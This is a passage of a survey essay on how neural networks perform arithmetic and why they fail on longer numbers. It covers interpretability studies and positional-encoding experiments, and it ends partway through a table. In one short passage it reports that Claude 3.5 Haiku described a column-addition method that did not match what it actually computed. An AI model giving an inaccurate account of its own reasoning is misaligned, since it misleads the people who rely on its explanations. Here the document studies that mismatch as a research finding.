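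The network compensates by using several circles, each with different pairs of numbers opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, the network got 32.8 percent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three. Changing the network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the Pizza in parallel.

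*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 14 is the only number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons raises the scores of a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and the right answer stands out because every group raises its score. Whether two networks use the same algorithm can therefore depend on how detailed the description of the algorithm is.

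### A bag of heuristics in larger models

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* examines the internals of four general-purpose language models that had no extra training in arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Its fullest results are for Llama3-8B, which reads each number up to 1,000 as one token. The operands and answers in test questions such as "226 − 68 =" were all in that range, so the model had to produce the whole answer in one forward pass.

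Their main method was activation patching. They ran the model on one question, such as 21 + 17, and saved each component's output. They then ran it on another, such as 226 − 68, but replaced one component's output with the saved version. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, the answer depended on that component. They repeated this for each attention head and MLP layer at each position in the question.

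A few attention heads copied the operands and the operator to the last position, where the middle and late MLP layers computed the answer. To test whether these components made up the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every other component with its average over many questions. The circuit still reproduced 96 percent of the model's performance, measured by the right answer's score relative to the highest score.

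They then looked at single neurons. When a neuron in an MLP layer responds to its input, it adds a fixed vector to the layer's output, which can raise the scores of particular answers. For each of the four operations, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to get the right answers. Roughly 45 percent of the neurons important for one operation were not important for the others.

Many of these neurons followed patterns a person could recognize. One responded to subtractions with answers between 150 and 180. Others responded to an even operand, an answer with a certain remainder or pattern of digits, or two equal operands. A program compared the questions that most activated each neuron with the questions each heuristic should cover, and counted an overlap above 60 percent as a match. It matched 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to heuristics. The researchers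 chose the list of heuristics themselves and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the model.

### Working out 226 − 68

The answer to 226 − 68 is 158. A neuron that activates for answers between 150 and 180 leaves 31 possibilities, and one that activates for answers ending in 8 reduces them to 158, 168 and 178. A neuron for even answers wouldn't help, because all three are even. The model needs a heuristic that separates them, such as one for a middle digit of 5 or for the remainder after division by 3, which is 2 for 158, 0 for 168 and 1 for 178. A second range that includes 158 but not 168 or 178 would also work.

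The neurons don't rule answers out, but add to the scores of the answers that fit. In a simplified version, each heuristic gives one point to every answer it fits:

| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Between 130 and 165 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 157 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 148 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The right answer scores only one point higher than any other number. If the neuron for answers ending in 8 did not respond, every number from 150 to 165 would tie.

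The model's real mistakes seem to come from weak or missing responses of this kind. The researchers compared 50 questions that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less. This counts against the researchers' initial idea that the model might have too few heuristics for those questions.

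A single heuristic can also involve a good deal of calculation. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 8 depends on information about 6 − 8 modulo 10, which is itself a small arithmetic problem. Finding the neuron doesn't explain how the network solved that problem.

### Removing the heuristics

A neuron's pattern might match a heuristic without contributing to the answer, so the researchers ran two knockout experiments. In the first, they switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic at a time, then tested the model on 100 questions that the heuristic should help with and 100 that it shouldn't. Accuracy on the relevant questions started at 95 percent and fell by an average of 29 percentage points. It fell less on the others. The model still got most of the relevant questions right, which makes sense if each answer depends on several heuristics and some neurons miss cases they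 should cover.

In the second experiment, the researchers used a single question's operands and correct answer to predict which heuristics should matter, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons from unrelated heuristics. This is the stronger result because the researchers could predict which neurons a question depended on from its numbers.

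They used the same method to check whether the heuristics had replaced an earlier mechanism. They examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, the earliest at which it did arithmetic well, to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually, without the sudden change seen in grokking. At each stage, the neurons that would remain in use at the end of training accounted for an average of 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution, and switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. They found no sign of a second mechanism.

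These results cover only numbers that fit in one token. The researchers note that models reading one digit at a time might work differently, because the methods people use depend on separating a number into digits.

### Helices in the same models

Other researchers found something closer to the circle method in similar models. In 2024, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on arithmetic depended on periodic components in its representations of numbers to add. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99.

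They describe each number's representation as a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with four circles:

helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The matrix *C* maps these nine values into the network's much larger vectors. The line represents the number's size, the circle of period 10 represents its last digit, and the circle of period 2 represents whether it is odd or even.

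To test whether the model uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first operand, then replaced that operand's vector with the helix fitted for the right one. At the most effective layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the right operand's full vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit. Removing the helix from the vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. The helix worked less well for some other tasks, such as integer division, so the models' number representations probably contain more than the helix.

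In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two operands' helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for *a* + *b*, and the later layers read the answer from it. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock. There is strong evidence that GPT-J builds a helix for the answer. For Pythia and Llama, they infer the Clock mainly from that helix, but a network could represent its answer as a helix without using the trigonometric identities. GPT-J gets about a fifth of these sums wrong.

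The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds most strongly when the answer is 8, 18 or 28 fits both the circle of period 10 and the heuristic "ends in 8". One with a longer period could look like a range heuristic over a limited set of numbers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* describes periodic features as only one part of a more varied mechanism.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Convergent Evolution* that a periodic pattern alone is weak evidence. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger peak at 10 than a transformer trained on the same text. Yet a simple classifier could read a number's last digit fairly reliably from the transformer's representation, but did no better than chance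 with the LSTM's. Fu and colleagues include Nanda's study among those that relied on such peaks, which seems unfair because Nanda and colleagues also removed the frequencies and measured how much worse the model performed.

### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. The study found separate pathways for coarse and fine-grained processing of numbers, according to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026).

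Such a combination could give the right answer without a separate step that carries 1 into the tens column. The last digits, 6 and 9, mean that the answer ends in 5. The nearest candidates are then 85, 95 and 105, so an estimate that is wrong by less than 5 is enough to select 95.

The model's description of its method did not match what it computed. Training text contains many explanations of how to carry digits, and a model can reproduce one of them regardless of how it reached its answer. A correct description of column addition is therefore poor evidence that the model adds in columns.

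### Reusing the same mechanism

Several studies from 2026 found that models reuse computations across different kinds of question more than we might expect if their arithmetic were a collection of unrelated patterns. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model added 6 + 8 = 14 and then converted 14 to February, even though it represents the months on a circle and could in principle have moved six places around it.

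The researchers showed this by moving part of the network's internal state from one question to another. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they moved the result for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer 14. Transfers from months to sums produced the predicted total in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too large, such as 114. The model could also add correctly and then fail to convert the total into a month. When the researchers transferred results from month questions the model had answered wrongly, the total was right in 63 percent of cases.

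Feucht and colleagues traced the shared addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2 percent of that layer's neurons. The neurons form groups, each of which computes the sum for a different period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This supports the idea that heuristic neurons and circles are two descriptions of the same mechanism. The periods match base-10 numbers even in questions about months, where a period of 12 would be more natural.

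To test whether the heuristic neurons also work across formats, Naganna and colleagues gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. In Llama-3-8B, a small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When the model got a calculation right in one format but wrong in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 percent of the mistakes, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

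This shows that the same neurons carry the answer in each format. It's weaker evidence that they compute the answer in the same way, because the copied activity comes from layers where the answer is already forming. On average, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, though for addition it was 53.9 percent.

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found similar arithmetic circuits for numerals and number words in five models. The models used a different circuit to spell out an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3 than to calculate it. The circuit a model uses therefore seems to depend more on the task than on how the input is written.

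A smaller network shows how such reuse can help with new questions. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer to add with wraparound at 59, sometimes using variables, as in *b* = 17 followed by *b* + 19. Attention looked up the variable's value, and one MLP did the addition whether or not the question contained variables. Tested alone, the addition circuit added 99.94 percent of all number pairs correctly. The whole network was 99.4 percent accurate on pairs it had never seen in training, either directly or through variables.

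These findings are consistent with the poor results Yan and colleagues got when they replaced digits with arbitrary letters. Number words, months and code are all common in training text, so a model has had many chances to connect them to its arithmetic, but arbitrary letters have no such connection.

### How tokenization shapes number representations

The focus on single-token numbers may have affected what these studies found. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on addition alone, starting from random weights, with a tokenizer that groups digits in threes. When the numbers had up to nine digits, each token of the answer had to satisfy

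*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000,

where *a* and *b* are the matching groups of three digits. To get the last group of 700 + 600 right, for example, the network has to output 300 and leave the 1 for the next group. With two different training methods, the networks learned circular representations from which a simple classifier could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

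When every operand and answer fitted in one token, the networks didn't need to wrap around, and their representations varied with the training method and the random starting weights. With one training method, one network grokked, while another with different starting weights never generalized. Llama also learned about numbers from ordinary text, so these results don't transfer directly to it, but they suggest that longer sums lead a network to learn a more uniform method.

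What the network learns also depends on the number base. In base 15, Fu and colleagues found periods of 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In base 16, the network learned no readable remainders, and 16 can't be written as a product of smaller numbers that share no common factor. The circles therefore appear to reflect the structure of the task rather than a fixed property of transformers.

### When do heuristics add up to an algorithm?

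*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* concludes that language models use neither memorization nor a robust algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe much the same models as running an algorithm. Part of this disagreement is about whether to use the word "algorithm" for a collection of partial constraints that the network always combines in the same way.

A method can be exact even if each of its parts only narrows down the answer. Suppose a machine computes only the remainders of a sum after division by 7, 11 and 13. Each remainder alone leaves at least 77 possible answers between 0 and 1,000, but all three together leave only one, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. Most people would call this an algorithm, even though no part of it finds the answer alone.

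How well a network handles sums it hasn't seen depends on whether its parts combine like conditions joined by AND or like alternatives joined by OR. The remainders combine with AND, since each one constrains every sum, including unseen ones, and the right answer must satisfy them all. With OR, each part handles only some sums and doesn't help with the rest. Memorization is the extreme case, with a separate part for each question. Llama3-8B seems to use a mixture. The last digit constrains every answer, but a neuron for answers between 150 and 180 covers only 31 of them, so the network needs other neurons for other ranges.

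A broader hypothesis is that neural networks do everything with simple heuristics and generalize by combining them in new ways. This may be true, but it explains little, because we can break any computation into simple steps if we allow enough of them. Even column addition consists of a 200-case table and an instruction to keep applying it.

Llama3-8B makes mistakes even on numbers below 1,000, and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* contrasts this with a genuine algorithm. But those mistakes could be slips in carrying out an algorithm, so the method's behaviour on larger numbers is better evidence. The remainder machine is exact for answers up to 1,000 and wrong on every larger one. Given 600 + 500, it would answer 99, which has the same three remainders as 1,100. A set of range neurons would also fail on larger answers, because no neuron covers them.

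The helix looks more promising, since a line and a circle can continue indefinitely. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found an abrupt change in GPT-J's representations at 100, where numbers gain a third digit. A helix that fits the numbers below 100 may not continue past that point.

When numbers take up several tokens, a network could reuse the same neurons to add each group of digits or have a separate set for each position. This matters because a shared set could extend to longer numbers even if it consisted entirely of heuristics. The studies of heuristics and helices in Llama and GPT-J can't distinguish these possibilities, because all their answers fit in one token. One test would be to find the neurons that add the last three digits of a nine-digit sum, switch them off, and measure whether accuracy falls as much on the other six digits.

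## Why does learning short sums not carry over to longer ones?

Even a network that reuses the same neurons for every column must feed them the right pair of digits. In 12345 + 67890, the 5 belongs with the 0 and the 4 with the 9. On paper we write one number under the other, so the matching digits line up. A transformer receives both numbers in a single line and has to use each digit's position to match it with the digit of the same place value.

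### Finding the matching digits

Suppose we train a network on five-digit sums, with one token per character, and then test it on eight-digit sums. Every answer has one digit more than the operands, with a leading zero if necessary, to keep the format regular. The sum 12345+67890=080235 takes 18 tokens. An eight-digit sum takes 27, so its last nine positions never occurred in training.

The distances between the latest token and the digits to be added also change with the length of the sum. When the network is about to write a digit of a five-digit sum, the two digits it has to add are always 6 and 12 tokens back from the latest token. In an eight-digit sum, they are 9 and 18 tokens back. A network that had learned to look back 6 and 12 tokens would begin the leftmost column of the eight-digit sum by adding the seventh digit of the first number to the fourth digit of the second, and could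 get the answer wrong even if it added those two digits correctly.

A network trained on sums of every length from one to five digits could learn how the distances depend on the length. But it could also fit those sums by learning a separate pair of distances for each length, which would not help it add eight-digit numbers.

### How positional encodings work

At each position, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for every position so far. It scores each comparison by multiplying the vectors' corresponding entries and adding the results (the dot product). The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses them to average information from those positions. To add a column, the network needs high scores at the two digits in that column. Positional encodings differ in how position affects the scores.

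A learned absolute encoding has a separate vector for each position and adds it to the vector of the token at that position. In our example, training adjusts the vectors for positions 1 to 18. The vectors for positions 19 to 27 either don't exist or still have their random starting values.

A sinusoidal encoding is also absolute, but it computes the vector for position *j* from a formula. The vector's entries are sin(*ωj*) and cos(*ωj*) for many frequencies *ω*. Position 27 therefore has a well-defined vector, although training never fitted the network's weights to it.

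Relative encodings use the distance between two tokens instead. T5, a language model from Google, adds a learned number to the score, depending on the distance. Each distance below 16 has its own number, longer distances share one with their neighbours, and all distances from 128 upwards share a single number. This lets the network handle any length, but it distinguishes long distances less precisely. In an eight-digit sum, one matching digit is 18 tokens back, and T5's encoding gives distances of 16, 17 and 18 the same number.

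*Train Short, Test Long* (2021) introduced ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between the two tokens. Each head has its own fixed rate, such as 1/2 or 1/256 per token. The penalty is defined at any distance, but it always lowers the scores of farther tokens more, so it can't make a head attend more to the token 9 places back than to the one 3 places back.

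Rotary encoding, which Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, call the industry standard, rotates the query and key vectors. In two dimensions, it turns a vector (*x*, *y*) at position *t* through the angle *tθ*:

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* cos *tθ* − *y* sin *tθ*, *x* sin *tθ* + *y* cos *tθ*)

The dot product of two vectors depends on their lengths and the angle between them. If *R*(*φ*) stands for a rotation through the angle *φ*, the score between a query *q* at position *t* and a key *k* at position *i* is

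*R*(*tθ*)*q* · *R*(*iθ*)*k* = *q* · *R*((*i* − *t*)*θ*)*k*.

The positions now appear only as the difference *i* − *t*. If *θ* is 10 degrees, the vectors at positions 17 and 11 rotate by 170 and 110 degrees, and those at positions 26 and 20 rotate by 260 and 200 degrees, so the difference is 60 degrees both times. A real network splits its vectors into many pairs of entries and rotates each pair at its own rate. Longer sequences can still cause problems because they produce distances, and so combinations of angles, that never occurred in training.

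Finally, a transformer can work without positional encoding if each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in nearly all language models. If a head spreads its attention evenly over *t* tokens, the marker at the start of the text gets a weight of 1/*t*, which reveals the current position. But the weights for neighbouring positions get closer together as the text gets longer, so the positions become harder to tell apart.

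### The 2023 comparison

In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared sinusoidal, T5, ALiBi and rotary positional encodings with no positional encoding. They trained transformers with about 107 million weights on ten tasks, including addition, sorting, copying a list of words and checking whether a row of digits contains an even number of 1s. For most tasks, training examples had lengths from 1 to 20 and test examples had lengths up to 40. Several later studies respond to this work.

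Nearly all the networks did almost perfectly on new examples within the training lengths. On longer examples, the networks with no positional encoding and those with T5's encoding ranked highest on average, ALiBi ranked in the middle, and rotary and sinusoidal encodings did poorly. These ranks are relative, so a high-ranked network may still have failed to solve the longer problems.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models with 1.3 billion weights on stretches of computer code up to 1,024 tokens long, one with no position encoding, one with ALiBi and one with rotary encoding. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. On files of 1,750 to 2,000 tokens, all three models scored about 2.4 with 1,024 tokens of context. With 1,400 tokens, the model with no encoding still scored 2.4 and ALiBi scored 2.6, but rotary scored 249. With 1,600, the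 model with no encoding scored 4.6 and ALiBi 4.1. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding*, likewise found that models with no encoding cope with longer texts than models with the common encodings but still reach a limit. They connect this limit with attention becoming distracted.

The comparison was arguably unfair to absolute encodings because, as *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out, the higher positions never occurred in training. In that paper's own experiments, training covered every position, and absolute encodings did better than no positional encoding. A model can therefore score low on longer inputs simply because it never saw some of the positions in training.

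### When a distance carries over

The poor results for rotary encoding are surprising, since its scores depend on distance alone. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026) found a task on which it does much better. They trained a network with a single attention head to read a row of random tokens and output the token a fixed number of places before the last. The rows had 8 to 16 tokens in training and up to 48 in tests.

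When the target was one place back, the network with rotary encoding was 100 percent accurate on the training lengths and 83 percent accurate at 48 tokens. With learned absolute encoding, accuracy dropped to about 7 percent, close to the 5 percent that guessing would give, as soon as the rows were longer than 16 tokens.

Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to what training selects. With rotary encoding, a head that gives its highest score to the token three places back in a 16-token row will do the same in a 48-token row, unless a token at one of the new, longer distances scores higher. In their tests, the head picked the correct distance at every length.

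With learned absolute encoding, training teaches the model nothing about positions beyond the sixteenth. Their vectors keep their random starting values or shrink towards zero under weight decay. The head keeps attending to some position inside the training range while the target moves further away. Stretching the trained vectors over the longer row, or reusing the last one, left accuracy at chance.

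Rotary accuracy still declines because softmax divides a fixed total among more tokens. If the other tokens each get, on average, a fraction *r* of the target's weight, then in a row of *L* tokens the target's own weight is

1 / (1 + (*L* − 1)*r*).

For targets three places back, Singh and colleagues estimated *r* at about 0.01. The target's weight is then about 87 percent in a 16-token row and 68 percent in a 48-token row. If *r* stayed the same at 1,000 tokens, the weight would be only 9 percent. The right token would still get more weight than any other, but most of what the head fetched would come from other tokens.

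The results for ALiBi also fit this account. ALiBi was about 97 percent accurate when the target was one place back but only 11 to 13 percent accurate when it was two places back, because it always penalises the farther token more.

This task suits rotary encoding because the right distance never changes. When a model adds longer numbers, the right distances grow, from 6 and 12 tokens to 9 and 18 in our example, so reusing the old distances exactly produces the wrong digits. Copying a list poses the same problem because the distance from a word to its copy grows with the length of the list. This probably explains some of rotary encoding's poor results in 2023, though Singh and colleagues did not test arithmetic.

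Nevermann and Gros isolated the effect of changing distances. They kept every text at 256 tokens, so that no position was new, and varied only the delay before a network had to copy ten tokens. The delay was 15 to 25 tokens in training and ranged up to 120 in tests. Networks with ALiBi, rotary and no position encoding all did well within the trained delays. Outside that range, networks with no encoding did best and rotary networks did worst, even though the rotary angles had all occurred in training. The rotary networks failed because related tokens were a different distance apart than in training.

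Training on a wider range of delays helped, but the gains grew more slowly than the range. The advantage of having no encoding also depended on network size, since small networks without one did poorly even on the delays they were trained on. Nevermann and Gros report the best of five runs for each encoding, though they say the runs differed little.

Similar failures occur when a problem gets deeper instead of longer. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) tested transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly, using learned, rotary and FIRE (a newer relative method) position encodings. The models learned to evaluate expressions with up to two levels of nesting, but their accuracy fell towards chance at three levels.

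### Why modulo 100 extends and modulo 101 does not

Sometimes a network succeeds on longer numbers because it ignores the extra digits. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with learned absolute positional encoding on sums in which the longer number had a fixed length. They padded the numbers with leading zeros so that each place value always had the same position.

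After training on five-digit sums, positions to the left of the fifth digit have only ever contained zeros, and the network has had no reason to use them. Xu and colleagues predicted that a network trained on *n*-digit sums would learn the function

*f*(*a*, *b*) = (*a* mod 10ⁿ) + (*b* mod 10ⁿ),

which keeps only the last *n* digits of each number, and their tests supported this. Given 12,345,678 + 11,111,111, a network trained on five digits would add 45,678 and 11,111 and answer 56,789. This is a real counterpart to Kripke's quus. It agrees with addition on every training sum, and on shorter ones, which the networks also got right.

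Jelassi and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks trained on addition modulo 100 could handle longer numbers, while networks trained on addition modulo 101 could not. This is because the networks learned to ignore all but the last four digits. They still get the right answer modulo 100, since the remainder after division by 100 is just the last two digits.

Every digit of a number affects its remainder modulo 101. For example, 12,345 + 11,111 = 23,456, which leaves a remainder of 24. A network trained on four digits drops both leading 1s and computes 2,345 + 1,111 = 3,456, which leaves 22. The answer is 2 too low because 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, so each lost ten thousand lowers the answer by 1. In a five-digit sum, the missing digits add up to between 1 and 18, so the answer is always wrong. With longer numbers, the missing part is a multiple of 101 in about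 one sum in 101, and the network then gets the right answer by chance.

Xu and colleagues tested this with networks trained on four-digit sums:

| Modulus | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 9 digits | Predicted for longer sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0% at 5 digits, then 1.0% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.7% | 33.3% |
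| 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 93.5% | 100% |

The case of 150 is especially convincing because few other explanations would predict a score of exactly one third. Ten thousand leaves a remainder of 100 when divided by 150, so losing 30,000, or any multiple of it, doesn't change the remainder. The results for 200 are a little below the prediction.

A sum modulo 100 depends only on the last two digits of each number, so a perfect score on nine-digit numbers modulo 100 is poor evidence that a network can add nine-digit numbers. Tests on longer inputs are informative only if the answer depends on the extra digits.

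Xu and colleagues also argue that relative encodings should let ordinary addition extend to longer numbers, because every column follows the same rule. A network trained on *n* digits could apply what it learned to each group of neighbouring columns in a longer number. It would fail on a column only when the *n* − 1 columns to its right all sum to 9. The probability of this is below 1/10ⁿ⁻¹, or below 1 in 10,000 for five digits.

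They cite earlier experiments in which networks extended addition from 5 to 20 digits and, with an encoding designed for arithmetic, from 20 to 100. But they measure distance in columns, whereas an ordinary relative encoding measures it in tokens, so they assume that the network can already match the digits. A network that worked this way would still be using a heuristic for carrying, like the four-column shortcut described earlier.

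### A network that has seen every column

A network might also fail on longer sums because its training data left out some combinations of digits and carries. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, ruled this out by training a tiny transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the format 49+07=056. These sums contain all 200 cases of the column rule, because the units column covers all 100 pairs of digits without an incoming carry and the tens column covers all 100 pairs with one.

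The network, which used a learned absolute encoding, got 92 percent of these sums right. Shintani then gave it the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, and its accuracy fell to 0.08 percent. The extra zeros shifted the digits without changing the numbers' values, so the third character, which had always been a plus sign in training, was now a digit.

Accuracy on the padded sums stayed below 0.1 percent with three other ways of encoding position, including simplified versions of methods designed for arithmetic, and with no position encoding at all. Adding the padded sums to the training data was the only change that helped much, and it raised accuracy to just 44 percent.

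A second problem appeared with genuine three-digit sums, where the network still got fewer than 1 percent right after training on padded sums with an encoding that gives digits of the same place value a shared position. In all its training sums, the hundreds digit of the answer was 1 if the tens column carried and 0 if it didn't, and the network treated that digit as a carry flag. In 241 + 320, the tens column doesn't carry, so a network using the flag would write 0 in the hundreds place instead of 5.

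Shintani added training examples designed to correct this, and the network switched from favoring the flag to favoring the true digit. Adding the same number of duplicate examples did not produce this switch, so it depended on the content of the new examples, not just on the extra training.

Yet the network still got under 5 percent of three-digit sums completely right, because it now had trouble combining the parts of the answer. When no carry entered the hundreds column, it got the first two of the four digits right in 69 percent of sums, but only 5 percent of those also had the correct last two. Shintani compared several kinds of further training, starting from a network with the carry problem repaired. More practice with the upper digits barely helped, and practice with the lower digits helped somewhat. Practice with the lower digits alongside the correct upper digits helped most. Accuracy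 was then 54 to 70 percent, depending on the type of three-digit sum, compared with 31 to 42 percent for a control.

The last stage used a slightly larger network. When it got the first two digits right but the answer wrong, the tens digit was the only mistake in at least 95 percent of cases. This digit tended to be too low when the tens column didn't carry and too high when it did. Examples aimed at this error raised accuracy on sums with four-digit answers from 66 to 82 percent.

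Each repair gave the network examples of what it was getting wrong, so the later scores don't measure length generalization. They do show that one low score can result from several separate faults, and that repairing one may barely change the score until the next is repaired too.

The network was also extremely small. It had one layer and vectors of 16 numbers, or a few thousand weights, and the larger version had two layers and vectors of 32. It hadn't learned its training sums perfectly, so a bigger network might not go through the same stages. But the carry flag probably isn't a result of the network's small size, because Xu and colleagues found the same limit in networks with six layers. They attribute the limit to the training data, in which the highest digit of the answer was only ever 0 or 1.

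Seeing all 200 cases was not enough because the network had seen most of them only in the units and tens columns. The hundreds column had contained only zeros and an occasional carry.

### Why random held-out sums miss this

Researchers often check for memorization by holding out a random fifth of the sums. Shintani tested this check with a simple program that records the column cases (the digits in a column and any carry into it) in the training sums and reuses them on the held-out sums. The program scored 100 percent with a random split, because the training sums contained every case it needed. It scored zero when the held-out set consisted of all the sums with certain pairs of units digits, or with certain combinations of tens digits and a carry.

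A random split of two-digit sums also keeps the layout the same, so it can't show that a network depends on the plus sign being the third character. No split of those sums, random or not, can show whether the network reads the hundreds digit as a carry flag or as a digit, because both readings give the same answer on all 10,000 of them.

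## Which changes let a model add longer numbers than it was trained on?

*Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2024) reports that when numbers are longer than those in training, networks have more trouble matching up the digits than adding them. In its tests, networks trained on sums of up to 10 digits often got 11-digit sums wrong by adding digits next to the ones they should have used. Most of the changes that have worked therefore make the right digits easier to find.

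### Reversed digits, index hints and randomized positions

The simplest change is to write the answer backwards, so that 478 + 356 gives 438 instead of 834. The first digit then depends only on 8 + 6, and each later digit depends on its own column and the carry from the one before. Nayoung Lee and colleagues showed in 2023 that small transformers learn addition better in this format and need fewer examples. But reversal doesn't help a network find which digits belong to the same column, and their networks did not learn to add numbers longer than those in their training data.

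In the same year, Hattie Zhou and colleagues introduced index hints, which are letters that label the columns. With these hints, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. After writing "b", the network can find the earlier b's and read the digits that follow them. Transformers learn this kind of lookup easily, but the hints double the length of the text, and the network has to write the letters as well as the digits.

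Longer sums use position numbers that never occur when a model trains only on short ones. Randomized positions address this by drawing the position numbers in training at random from a range longer than any test input, then assigning them in increasing order. Three tokens might be numbered 4, 19 and 57 instead of 1, 2 and 3, so the network gets used to large position numbers while it trains on short sums.

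### From 40 digits to 100, in some runs

Zhou and colleagues combined all three changes with FIRE, a relative positional encoding. FIRE adjusts each attention score by

*f*( log(*c* × distance + 1) / log(*c* × position + 1) ),

where *f* is a small learned network, *c* is a learned number and "position" is that of the latest token. For short texts, a learned minimum replaces the position. The fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the text is, so *f* never receives a value far outside the range it saw in training.

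A transformer with 25 million weights, trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits, got more than 98 percent of 100-digit sums right in the best of ten runs. Without index hints, none of the four position encodings tested let the model add longer numbers than it had trained on, and FIRE, a relative encoding, did badly even on 40-digit sums. With the digits in their normal order, FIRE's accuracy declined beyond 60 digits. Randomized positions helped FIRE a great deal but made KerpleLog, another relative encoding, worse.

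All ten runs used the same training data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They all learned the training lengths perfectly, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. Zhou and colleagues also tested three sets of starting weights with five orderings of the data. The order also made a large difference, although some starting weights led to good results whatever the order. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes these results as ranging from near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits to 0 percent at 90.

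Larger networks didn't solve the problem. A network with 5 million weights got 80 percent of 100-digit sums right and outperformed one with 268 million. Stronger weight decay helped only slightly. Accuracy on long sums rose and fell within a single training run, while accuracy on the training lengths stayed near perfect.

The best of ten runs shows that a network trained with this recipe can learn a procedure that extends to 100 digits, but it doesn't show that networks usually will. Someone who trained a single network and tested it only on sums of up to 40 digits couldn't tell whether it had learned such a procedure.

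The networks' mistakes on 100-digit sums mostly looked like slips. Zhou and colleagues found that more than 90 percent of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, leaving out two runs with almost no right answers. Errors were about as common in columns with a carry as in columns without one.

### Giving matching digits the same position number

With index hints, the network still has to connect each letter to the digit beside it. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha and colleagues, 2024) puts the same information into the positional encoding. It uses learned absolute positions but gives digits with the same place value the same position number.

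For 653 + 49 = 702, they pad the numbers with zeros and reverse the answer, which gives 653+049=2070. If the numbering happens to start at 6, the tokens get these position numbers:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position number | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

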